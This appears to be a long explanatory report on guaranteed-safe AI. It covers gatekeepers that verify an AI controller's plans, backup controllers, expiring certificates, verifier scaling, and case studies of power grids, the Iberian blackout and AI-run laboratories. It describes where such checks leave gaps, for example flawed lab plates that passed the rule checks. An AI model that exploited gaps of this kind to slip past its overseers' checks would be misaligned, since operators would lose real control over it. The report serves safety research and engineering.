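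For the vessel, the plan is the AI's command followed by −5 for as long as necessary. The plan passes the check exactly when *u* ≤ 78 − *x*, so the check enforces the rule from the beginning of this section without anyone having derived it.

The plan must end somewhere safe. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and a drone could land. Fast fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop, but they could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

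One test simulated groups of F-16 fighters flying towards one another across a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system meant for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. The black-box architecture, which was required to keep aircraft 1,500 feet apart, kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft fell into a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

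That half-foot margin calls for some caution because the decision module checked the aircraft's plans by simulating them once, with no wind or sensor error. The guarantee therefore applies only when both are absent. A separate test on seven simulated robots allowed for bounded errors, and the check took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, but the robots were modeled with much simpler, linear equations.

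### Certificates that expire

Some assumptions hold only for a limited time. Suppose scale builds up in the vessel's cooling pipes and weakens the strongest cooling command by up to 0.1 a week, starting from −5. The proof requires a backup of −2 or stronger at the limit, so it holds for 30 weeks. Engineers can issue a 20-week certificate, then measure the cooling again and issue another.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same approach for AI systems in general. An operator would deploy a system for a limited period, and the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode if nobody had verified it again by the end. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time to prepare the next certificate. The certificate also has to cover the shutdown, because a system certified only until midnight could be within its limits at midnight but certain to break them a minute later.

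Ammann uses this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer the complaint that proofs will only ever cover short periods. She argues that with a black-box simplex design, the check on the advanced controller may need to look only a couple of steps ahead, as long as it establishes that the backup can recover from there. This is a good answer where a reliable safe state exists, but it moves much of the difficulty to the backup, whose plan must remain safe indefinitely, and it doesn't keep the model accurate.

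Dalrymple wanted his programme to explore runtime checks alongside proofs completed before deployment. A fast verifier could form part of the AI system, and if it was fast enough, it could also guide the AI during training. He thought it might be infeasible to build a verifier that was sound, fast and usable in training for any but trivial world models.

### How large a system can engineers verify?

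The usual obstacle is the number of state variables, the quantities needed to describe the system at a given moment. The vessel has one, so a verifier that divides each variable's range into 100 slices has 100 cells to check. Four variables give 100 million cells, and ten give 10<sup>20</sup>, too many for any computer to check. Computer scientists call this state-space explosion. Certificates were meant to ease the problem because they don't require listing every cell, but checking a learned certificate usually involves dividing up the space again.

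A recent method from Vertovec and colleagues sets simple upper and lower limits on the neural network and the system's equations, region by region, and splits any region where the limits are too loose to be conclusive. On two test problems it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for an established solver on the same networks. On two more it finished in 25 and 145 seconds, while the solver timed out. The largest network had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, which is very small by the standards of modern AI.

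These gains in speed have not removed the problem of dimension. Two further tests included a controller's commands. The first had two state variables and apparently took 6 seconds and 4,608 regions. The second was the cart-pole, a standard exercise with four variables in which a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged on top. It apparently took 36 minutes and about 3 million regions. The problems differ in other ways, but the second needed far more regions even though its count corresponds to fewer slices per variable, roughly 42 compared with 68.

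At 42 slices per variable, a system with ten variables would need around 16 million billion regions, and the same desktop computer would take more than 300,000 years. A million times more computing power would cut this to about four months, but adding two more variables would raise it to around 600 years. This is a crude extrapolation, since a method that splits regions only where necessary may do better on an easy problem. Ren and colleagues also worked at a small scale, with test systems of two to four variables.

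Both studies assumed no disturbances and equations that describe the system's motion exactly, whereas the vessel's proof had to hold for every *w* between −2 and 2. The published sizes are therefore an optimistic guide to what engineers could certify in a real plant.

| System | State variables | States covered by the check | Disturbances allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test, Vertovec and colleagues | 2 | All in the region | None | 6 seconds |
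| Cart-pole, Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | All in the region | None | 36 minutes |
| Seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues | 28 | Those reachable under one plan | Bounded | 2 milliseconds |
| Fifteen F-16s, Mehmood and colleagues | 240 | One simulated path | None | Simulation at 55 times real speed per aircraft |

The runtime checks can handle far more variables because each check only has to establish that one plan is safe from the present state, though it must be repeated at every step. Operators cannot use these checks to predict how often the backup will take over from the AI. That may matter a great deal to a factory owner, because a decision module that rejected every proposal would be safe but would never let the AI do any work.

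In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) concludes that methods for building proofs into training still either need an accurate model of the dangers, need fully known equations, or do not scale to large domains. Ammann acknowledges that proving directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible, and is betting on learned certificates instead. AI is likely to get much better at finding these certificates, but checking them can also be slow. In the cart-pole test, all 36 minutes were spent checking a certificate that already existed. For large systems, designers will need certificates that take less computation to check, simpler models that still leave nothing out, or a way to prove parts of the system separately and combine the proofs.

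## Can AI run an electricity grid within proved limits?

Electricity grids are a natural test case for guaranteed-safe AI because they already have a written safety rule and a check that every operating plan must pass. Engineers also understand the physics well and keep lists of the main components. It is less clear how much AI can do within the rule, and whether the models behind the check include the events that cause blackouts.

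### The rule grids already follow

Grid operators decide how much each power station should generate, a task called dispatch. The MIT engineer Priya Donti explains in MIT News' *3 Questions* that supply has to match demand at every moment, even though customers don't tell operators in advance how much power they will use. Lines overheat if they carry too much current, and equipment can disconnect or be damaged if the voltage is too high or too low. Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one component, such as a line or a generator.

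Suppose a town uses 150 megawatts (MW). A distant generator can supply it for £20 per megawatt-hour over two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. A second generator, beside the town, costs £50 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest plan buys all the power from the distant generator and costs 150 × £20 = £3,000 an hour, with 75 MW on each line. If one line trips (disconnects automatically), all 150 MW shifts to the other line, which then carries 50 per cent more than its limit. That line soon trips too, and the town loses power.

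The secure plan takes only 100 MW from the distant generator and 50 MW from the local one. It costs 100 × £20 + 50 × £50 = £4,500 an hour. If one line trips, the other carries exactly 100 MW. The town pays an extra £1,500 an hour for protection against a failure that may not happen for years.

In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the world model here is the network's equations plus a list of single failures, and the specification is the set of limits. The list includes only single failures partly to limit computing time, since a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures but 499,500 possible pairs. Covering pairs also costs money, because to survive the loss of both lines, the town would have to take all its power from the local generator, at £7,500 an hour.

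### Where AI comes in

Forecasting is the least risky use. *AI for the Grid*, a report from the American policy institute CSIS, describes tools that predict demand, wind and sunshine in finer detail than older methods. Some also predict how much power a line can carry, which is more in cool or windy weather because the line is less likely to overheat. If the forecast raises each line's limit to 120 MW, the town's secure plan costs £3,900 instead of £4,500. But the proof then depends on the forecast being right, and if the wind drops, the plan may no longer be secure.

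AI can also find dispatch plans faster. AC optimal power flow is the full calculation of the cheapest plan that obeys the physics of alternating current. It takes so much computing that operators use approximations instead. Donti describes these as often wrong, and more so as grids add wind and solar power. A neural network trained on thousands of solved cases can produce an answer almost instantly, but nothing ensures that the answer respects the limits.

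Suppose the neural network proposes 130 MW from the distant generator and 20 MW from the local one, which breaks the N-1 rule. The simplest repair is to cut the distant generator's output to 100 MW, but that leaves supply 30 MW short, so the local generator's output must rise to make up the difference. On a real grid, each change alters the flows on many lines, and fixing one violation can cause another. Some researchers instead use the network's answer only as a starting point, to save time for a conventional solver that enforces the limits.

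A safety filter works like the heated vessel's gatekeeper. It calculates the flows after every listed failure and approves the plan only if all the flows are within limits. If the filter rejects the plan, the operator can keep using the previous one, but only briefly, because demand keeps changing. The filter therefore needs a fallback that can produce a new safe plan, such as a conventional solver with a cautious approximation.

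The third method is to prove in advance how badly the neural network could break a limit, for any pattern of demand in a given range. Venzke and colleagues introduced such guarantees for neural networks used for power flow in 2020. They rewrote the neural network as an exact optimisation problem and searched for the demand that caused the worst violation. This worked for networks of moderate size, but they used linearised power flow, a simplified version of the physics.

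### What a linearised proof leaves out

Linearised power flow usually ignores losses, assumes every voltage is at its nominal value, and tracks only the power that does useful work. Alternating current also involves reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and its electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. It still takes up line capacity, and it largely determines the voltage, which rises when equipment supplies reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it.

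In the town's secure plan, one line carries 100 MW after the other trips. If it also carries 30 megavars (the unit of reactive power), the total is √(100² + 30²), or about 104, which is over the limit. A proof that used the linearised model would have approved this plan, so the model is not a sound overapproximation.

Engineers can sometimes restore soundness by adding a margin. If they can show that the line never carries more than 30 megavars, limiting it to 95 MW of useful power is enough, and this costs the town another £150 an hour. A margin doesn't work for voltage, because a model in which every voltage is fixed cannot represent the requirement that voltages stay within limits.

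### Proofs with the full physics

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, use the full equations. During training, a fast verifier calculates an upper bound on the worst violation the neural network could cause, and the network is adjusted to reduce that bound. A slower, more precise verifier then checks the finished network. Giraud and colleagues tested the method on four standard model grids with 57 to 793 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Demand at each bus could range from 60 to 100 per cent of its nominal level.

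The networks' plans cost within about 4 per cent of the conventional solver's. Networks that predicted only generator settings, with a solver calculating the rest, were 40 to 140 times faster than the full calculation. Networks that predicted every voltage were roughly 7,000 to 60,000 times faster. The table gives the worst voltage violations for this second design, as a percentage of nominal voltage beyond the permitted range.

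| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved bound | Training with verifier: worst in 5,000 tests | Training with verifier: proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0% | 344% | 0% | 13% |
| 118 | 3% | 132% | 2% | 38% |
| 300 | 13% | 273% | 8% | 37% |
| 793 | 1% | 5,300% | 5% | 35% |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the proved bound. A bound of 5,300 per cent mostly reflects how loose the verifier's estimate was. Training with the verifier cut that bound about 150-fold, to 35 per cent, which is a real advance but still far too much. The usual European range for a 400-kilovolt (kV) grid is 380 to 420 kV, or 5 per cent either side of nominal. Giraud and colleagues accept that the bound may have to come down further before operators could use such networks widely. They proved that the network for the smallest grid never overloads a line.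 However, when they write that they "verify" all the limits, they mean that they prove an upper bound on the size of each violation, and most of those bounds are above zero.

Another drawback of predicting every voltage is that the demand these voltages imply at each bus can differ from the real demand. On the largest grid, the difference was about 15 per cent on average. A bound on the predicted state therefore applies to a grid with slightly different demand. The networks that predict only generator settings avoid this because the solver balances the grid exactly. But the verifier cannot compute bounds through the solver, so it can bound what happens at the generators but not on the lines.

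These bounds also apply only to a grid with every line in service and settled flows, so they do not establish that a plan satisfies N-1 or cover the seconds after a failure. For now, a filter that checks each plan before use offers a stronger guarantee than a proof about the neural network.

### Small devices and control rooms

Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries could adjust when they use power, but a central computer cannot easily calculate and send instructions to all of them. SAGEflex, one of the application projects that ARIA funded, works on this problem. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes its approach as multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to coordinate by trial and error. Grid operators and energy companies are held back from adopting this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

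In an invented example, 100 electric cars are plugged in on a street whose cable can carry 400 kilowatts (kW). Each charger draws 7 kW, so if every car starts charging when the price drops, they draw 700 kW. Limiting every charger to 4 kW protects the cable whatever the AI does, but cars charge slowly even when only a few are plugged in. A coordinating AI could let up to 57 cars charge at full power, but safety would then depend on the coordination, or on a filter that checks the total.

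The SAGEflex team set out to build a graded series of test problems and a software platform, then to connect the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper. The team lists two main results so far: a training method for large groups of devices that takes account of network limits and uncertainty, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help keep the grid's frequency steady by capping the power their processors use. Both are control methods, and taking account of limits during training does not prove that the controllers will obey them.

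Grid control rooms use AI mostly to advise operators. CSIS cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 per cent of grid operators used AI to manage or plan their equipment, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on it for critical decisions.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The blackout affected about 55 million people (Bialek, 2026). That June, before investigators had established the causes, Dalrymple (2025) argued in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that AI with proved limits could help prevent such events. One of his sample requirements was that the voltage must never drop below a set level, but the problem in Spain turned out to be rising voltage.

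Forty-nine experts from grid operators and regulators across Europe carried out the official investigation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on their findings, identifies no single cause. Changes in reactive power explain much of what happened. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it and pushes the voltage up. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when they generated less, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose again.

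Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence. Just after noon, power flows began to swing back and forth, and investigators traced the first swings to power converters in southern Spain. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and cutting exports, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rose further.

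At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW of generation. The disconnected plants had also been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, according to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's report, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW tripped near Badajoz, and another 928 MW followed within about two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage, which tripped more generation. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and five seconds later their grids had collapsed.

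### Would a typical model have included it?

The operators' calculations showed that the grid was N-1 secure throughout the morning, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The table compares the main events with a typical security model, which uses the full physics, tests one failure at a time and assumes that everyone follows the rules.

| Event | Inside the typical model? |
|---|---|
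| A transformer carrying 355 MW tripped | Yes, as a single failure, but the model would not have predicted it at that voltage |
| Wind and solar plants absorbed less reactive power as their output fell | Yes, though a linearised model would miss it |
| Conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than required | No |
| Plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood | No |
| Rooftop solar panels switched off as the voltage rose | No, because operators could not observe most of them |
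| Each disconnection caused others | No |

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the transformer near Granada tripped when the transmission grid beside it was at only 417.9 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV. The voltage was probably higher on the transformer's other side, in the local network that collects power from renewable plants. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes the overvoltage at these collecting substations as unobservable. A runtime monitor measuring only the transmission grid would have recorded an acceptable voltage just before the collapse began.

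Red Eléctrica (2025) states that its daily calculations always assume that generators meet their obligations, and that on this day conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power they should have. Even full compliance would not have guaranteed this response at any particular moment, because a plant counted as compliant if its voltage control was adequate in 75 per cent of the five-minute samples in each hour (EPRI, *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation*, 2026). The calculations therefore assumed more than the rule required.

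The two organisations had reasons to emphasise different faults. Red Eléctrica ran the grid, and two companies that own power stations sponsored the review by EPRI, an American research institute. EPRI stresses that the number of large plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of the year. Government of Spain (2025) reports that one of ten such plants withdrew the evening before and that Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the day. Red Eléctrica had run a security assessment that morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement.

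Red Eléctrica counts the failures up to "N-12". Many of them had a common cause, the high voltage, and some resulted directly from earlier ones, so the event was far less unlikely than twelve independent failures would be. A model that treats failures as independent would greatly underestimate the chance of such a chain.

The specification was also too weak. Spain allowed the grid to operate at up to 435 kV, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage. An AI controller proved to keep the grid at or below 435 kV could therefore have met its specification while leaving no margin before generators began to disconnect.

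### Could a better model have prevented it?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can fairly reply that the cascade involved no unknown physics. Six days earlier, the voltage in parts of south-western Spain had gone above 440 kV and some grid users had disconnected, so engineers had evidence that high voltage could cause disconnections. The investigators' simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A more cautious model could have assumed that plants might absorb less reactive power than they promised and disconnect early. The verifier would then have rejected the day's plan until operators added more voltage control.

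It is difficult to decide how cautious the model should be. If it assumes that every plant could disconnect at any voltage, no plan passes. To make more realistic assumptions, engineers need the real settings of equipment owned by thousands of people and companies. This information is hard to get even after a disaster. EPRI reports that investigators of a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025 went door to door collecting records from thousands of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. Investigators of the Iberian blackout also struggled to get good data from several Spanish companies.

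Models can also be wrong about equipment that operators know is there. In Brazil in 2023, the loss of a single 500 kV line started a cascade that cut power to about 30 million people, the kind of failure the N-1 rule exists to prevent. EPRI explains that the operator's models did not accurately represent how inverters would respond, so its staff did not know the grid was at risk.

The Iberian blackout also shows how hard it is to give a grid a backup controller. Spain and Portugal had automatic systems that disconnect customers when generation runs short. They worked as designed, but they respond to low frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage. A car can pull over and a heated vessel can cool down, but shutting down a grid causes the blackout that the backup is meant to prevent. The backup therefore has to keep the grid running, with different responses for different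 emergencies.

Speed also mattered. Operators sought another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, were available and faster, but at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest by hand. The investigators recommend switching them automatically, which would not require AI. A verified AI controller might choose better among many such actions, but much of the benefit would come from having equipment that acts within seconds, whatever controls it.

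### How closed is a grid?

A national grid is only partly closed. Operators know where the large lines and power stations are and can limit what most of them do. But weather, markets and customers constantly affect the grid from outside, even in normal operation.

Weather is the easiest of these to bound. A solar plant's output is always between zero and its capacity, and forecasts narrow the range. Covering the remaining uncertainty requires reserves, which cost money.

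Markets are harder because they make many plants act together. When prices turn negative, the owners of wind and solar plants may all cut output within minutes. On 1 April 2025, according to EPRI, generation in France fell by about 9,000 MW in half an hour, mostly at wind and solar plants. A model can include fast changes in output, but market rules also change. Spain had moved one of its markets from hourly to 15-minute trading periods only the month before the blackout.

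Ammann's argument that individual behaviour averages out holds for kettles, which people switch on for unrelated reasons, but not for devices that all respond to the same signal. Each rooftop solar system is tiny, but many have similar protection settings, so a rise in voltage can switch off large numbers of them together. AI-controlled cars and batteries could also switch together in response to a price, unless their controllers have limits on the combined effect.

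Regulators can make the grid a more closed environment, and most of the investigators' recommendations would do so. The investigators want Spain to keep to the 380 to 420 kV range, wind and solar plants to respond to voltage directly, and grid operators to check when each plant's protection will disconnect it. They also want plants to change output more smoothly. Denmark already limits how fast generators may change output, to between 1 and 20 per cent of capacity a minute. These measures work only if someone checks that plant owners comply.

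Given what verifiers can now handle, AI could reasonably propose dispatch plans for a national grid if an independent check had to approve each one. That check would need to model the full physics and make cautious assumptions about generators, and the guarantee would cover only the listed failures. A proof that an AI will never cause a national blackout is much further off. Smaller sites, such as a battery site or a substation where one owner controls all the equipment, are better places to start because engineers can inspect every device and measure what crosses the boundary.

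## Can AI-run laboratories and factories be closed well enough to verify?

One owner usually controls everything inside a laboratory or factory, so engineers can close it far more tightly than a national grid. Laboratories and factories are also easier to stop. At A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, the robots halt when a rack jams or a sample spills. A graduate student then gets an alert and can try to fix the problem remotely, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Factories are much easier to verify than laboratories because they mostly repeat what people already know how to do, while a laboratory exists to find out what its world model does not yet contain.

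### How a cloud laboratory works

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that people use remotely through software. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting AI agents to instruments, describes one example, Emerald Cloud Lab, which accepts experiments through a programming interface and has robots carry them out. In the Boston laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm. A track carries samples between carts in plates, which are plastic trays with up to 384 small wells that each hold a separate reaction.

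An experiment begins as a file that lists the contents of every well on a plate. Software checks the file, converts it into instructions for the instruments and schedules the run. Robots dispense the liquids, then move the plate to an incubator and on to an instrument that measures the result. The person or AI that designed the experiment receives the data and can use them to design the next one.

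A gatekeeper could check most of this before anything moves.

| Part of the experiment | What a gatekeeper can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents | Every ingredient is on the approved list, and no forbidden pair meets in a well | A bottle has the wrong label |
| Quantities | The total fits in the well, and there is enough stock | A dispenser delivers too much |
| Temperatures and times | Each step stays within its limits | A busy instrument delays the next step |
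| Sequence of steps | No robot pipettes into a covered plate or an empty well | A plate sits crookedly on its stand |

Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that reactions planned for 20 hours at Ginkgo sometimes ran for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. The extra time did no harm to a reaction that makes protein at 30 °C, but it could matter for a mixture that slowly heats itself. A proof about one customer's experiment therefore has to include a limit on how long other customers' experiments can delay it.

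*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for AI-run laboratories, borrows a method from databases to keep the plan and the equipment consistent. The software logs the AI's request, reserves the equipment so that no other program can use it, simulates the whole operation, and checks the simulation against the safety limits. The robots act only after the simulation passes, and the software then confirms that the result matches the plan. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) includes this pre-execution check in a larger design, but no one has yet done systematic safety tests on real hardware.

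### What AI-directed laboratories have achieved

The largest of the recent studies, by Smith and colleagues, was a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, designed mixtures to make a fluorescent test protein more cheaply through cell-free protein synthesis, which uses machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. OpenAI's own summary, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), counts 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

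Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument instructions, and GPT-5 only chose what went into the wells. After the first results varied too much between identical wells, staff reformulated several ingredients and tested them by hand. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. That round was also the first to use cell extract and DNA that staff had improved, so it is hard to tell how much the outside information contributed. If it contributed much, sealing the AI off from new information would make it noticeably less effective.

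Other systems also keep people involved. MIT's CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries and ran 3,500 tests to find a catalyst that gave record power in one type of fuel cell. It drew on human feedback as well as published papers, according to MIT's *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments*. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) explains that AutoLabs, which turns plain-language requests into robot instructions, requires a person to verify the instructions before each run. R&D World reports that the AutoLabs robot could fully carry out only two of five test experiments.

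These studies measured scientific performance, and their samples are too small to establish safety. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a few demonstrations cannot reveal how often rare hazards occur. Even if all 480 of Ginkgo's plates had run without an accident, that would show only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 160 plates, with 95 per cent confidence.

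### Faults that passed the checks

Ginkgo's laboratory ran a design only if it passed a set of software rules about layout, ingredients and volumes. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some would fail. Two flawed plates still got through. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the fixed volume of a base ingredient to make room for others, and the wells ended up with more than the intended 20 microlitres. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. Neither mistake was dangerous, and the team added a rule to prevent the first from recurring, but such a check covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to write a rule for.

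Google's VERID system goes further and simulates every block of commands before the robots carry it out, tracking volumes, positions, equipment and time. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the system with food dyes and water. The simulation rejected a plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together, because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long.

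The AI misdiagnosed a fault in a series of dilutions, each of which should have halved the amount of dye. It blamed poor mixing, but a person who watched the video found two other causes. The robot was pipetting from the very bottom of each well, where dense dye collected, so 68 to 70 per cent was carried over each time instead of 50. Some tips also pressed against the floor of the well and were partly blocked. In a later experiment, the AI worked out by itself that dye clinging to the inside of the tips had added 41 per cent to some doses.

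The simulation's arithmetic was correct in both cases, but it assumed that liquids transfer more precisely than they do. If the dye had been a hazardous chemical, a proof about its concentration would have been wrong. A gatekeeper could allow for this with a sound overapproximation. If any transfer might deliver up to 41 per cent too much, the gatekeeper should approve no more than 7 microlitres of an ingredient that must stay below 10. Engineers would first have to establish that 41 per cent is the worst case.

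Written safety rules have gaps too. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji et al., 2026) uses a language model to translate laboratory rules into automatic checks. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check that blocks the robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other. In a simulated test with 70 unsafe situations, checks based on the model's translations caught 41, while checks based on perfect translations caught 54. The other 16 needed kinds of check that the system did not have, such as one that tracks heat-releasing reactions. A better language model could raise the number caught from 41 to 54, but someone would have to add the missing chemistry to catch the rest.

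### Discovery against closure

A barrier certificate needs equations for how the system behaves. *Safe-SDL* writes them in the form

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *x* is the state of the equipment, *g*(*x*)*u* is the effect of the controller's command *u*, and *f*(*x*) is everything that happens without a command, including the heat from a reaction. Chemists have measured *f* for familiar reactions, but for a new mixture it may be what the experiment is meant to discover. In that case, the proof needs a limit that holds whatever *f* turns out to be.

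Using small quantities can limit the damage from a reaction, even when nobody knows what the reaction is. A 20-microlitre drop weighs about 0.02 grams. If engineers assume that a reaction could release up to 30 kilojoules per gram, about seven times as much as TNT, the drop could release at most 600 joules, enough to warm a one-kilogram steel block by about 1 °C. That might ruin the plate holding the drop, but a sturdy enclosure could contain it. This limit assumes that the drop is sealed, because oxygen from the air could add to the energy released.

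At larger scales the same argument stops being useful. For a two-litre vessel, the assumed ceiling is 60 megajoules, equivalent to about 14 kilograms of TNT. Few laboratories could contain that, so the engineers would need to know something about the reaction.

| Property | Does a limit hold for a new substance? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Yes, for liquids added | Dispensers and containers have known sizes |
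| Total energy | Yes, in small sealed samples | Chemical energy per gram has a ceiling |
| Pressure | Yes, if the vessel is strong enough | A small sample can make only so much gas |
| Starting materials | Yes | The owner controls what enters |
| Toxicity | No | Some substances kill in amounts far below a milligram |
| Growth of a new organism | No | A few cells can become billions |

A sealed enclosure can protect staff from an unknown poison, but the danger returns when someone takes the product out. A list of permitted starting materials doesn't remove this danger, because harmless ingredients can combine into harmful products. Delley and colleagues suggest adding a check that would flag any attempt to make DNA or RNA and send the sequence for screening.

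Discovery can also lengthen the list of ingredients. During the Ginkgo study, GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients. Staff bought those that were commercially available, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Each new ingredient enlarges the world model. If a list grows from 40 ingredients to 60, the number of pairs to check for dangerous reactions rises from 780 to 1,770, and most of Ginkgo's mixtures had far more than two ingredients.

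Runtime monitors raise a similar difficulty. A departure from the model on a production line is a fault, and stopping is usually right, but in a laboratory it may be either a discovery or a mistake. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in one of Google's experiments the AI seemed to have found a better molecule, but control tests showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. A monitor that stopped the laboratory at every surprise would defeat the laboratory's purpose. A better design would stop work only when temperature, pressure or another safety quantity leaves its permitted range, and would only record unexpected scientific results.

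Designers can therefore treat the robots' operations and the chemistry separately. Ginkgo's robots performed much the same operations on every plate, and only the recipes changed. Engineers can measure those operations until they know the limits of each, and keep samples small enough that an unfamiliar reaction can do little damage. This approach suits work on tiny samples, such as drug screening, but not research on explosives, large reactors or dangerous microbes.

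### Production lines and industrial plant

A factory may make the same product thousands of times, while Ginkgo's laboratory usually made four copies of each mixture on a plate. The factory's engineers can therefore measure how much heat a step releases and how long it takes, and base the world model on those records. They have to keep measuring, because a new supplier or a worn part can make the records misleading.

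Factories can also often run without an AI making decisions during production. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and manufacturing instruments. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the agent in each of the four published pilots wrote a fixed script that then ran without it. A verifier could check every branch of such a script once, before the factory used it. The safety limits are in a reference file generated from plain-language descriptions. LabGuard's results suggest that people should check this file carefully, because a correct script can still follow a wrong limit.

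Some processes need continuous adjustment. The best-known example of AI controlling such a process is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. At first the AI advised human operators, but by 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly, with average savings of about 30 per cent. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of possible actions. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently, then chose the one that would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. The local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

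This arrangement resembles the simplex architecture, but the check can enforce only what it can calculate. It can easily verify that a command keeps a pump below its maximum speed. Verifying that the servers will then stay cool enough requires a prediction, and DeepMind's predictions came from neural networks trained on past data. The effects of commands that passed the check were therefore tested through use.

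In 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that a similar AI controller, trained by trial and error in a simulator, had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Distillation columns separate liquids by boiling point. The plant adopted the controller for regular use the following year. The trial is good evidence that the AI can cope with ordinary conditions, but 35 days may not include a blocked pipe or a failed valve. A certificate would have to cover such events or rely on a shutdown system that doesn't depend on the AI.

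### A drug-search assistant

Mateusz names two dangers of the drug-search assistant, an example of bounded AI: a reaction could damage equipment, and a drug could turn out to have disastrous effects.

To guard against the first, a trusted person or a non-AI automated system would assess every experiment before it ran. A person would struggle to keep up with Ginkgo's pace, which averaged between two and three plates a day with 78 mixtures on each. An automated system could keep up, and for small samples it could enforce limits on volume, energy and starting materials. This part of the proposal could become a proper gatekeeper, although the proof would still depend on accurate dispensers and correct labels.

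The assistant would also search the internet, which is harder to justify because it connects the assistant to the open world. Mateusz's limits on the assistant's abilities would reduce the danger, but they would require a specialised model, since leading general models are now very good at programming. A simpler safeguard would be a stored copy of the scientific literature that staff could update regularly. The assistant would miss some new results, but it would have no live connection for sending anything out.

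For the second danger, Mateusz suggests favouring molecules similar to already tested drugs and trying them on simulated organs. Similarity lowers the risk but sets no upper limit on it, because a small change to a molecule can greatly change its effects. Favouring similar molecules also steers the search away from new kinds of drug, where an AI might be most useful. A simulated organ can reveal only the effects its makers included. The proposal therefore relies mainly on its last safeguard, long trials on animals and people. These trials can find harm that no laboratory model predicted, but they cannot prove that a drug is safe.

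## Can a digital twin be trusted as the model behind a proof?

Some data centres and factories already have a detailed computer model of their equipment, called a digital twin, which is an obvious candidate for the model the verifier uses. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), an American advisory report, defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Measurements from the plant keep the twin up to date, and the twin's predictions influence how people or software run the plant.

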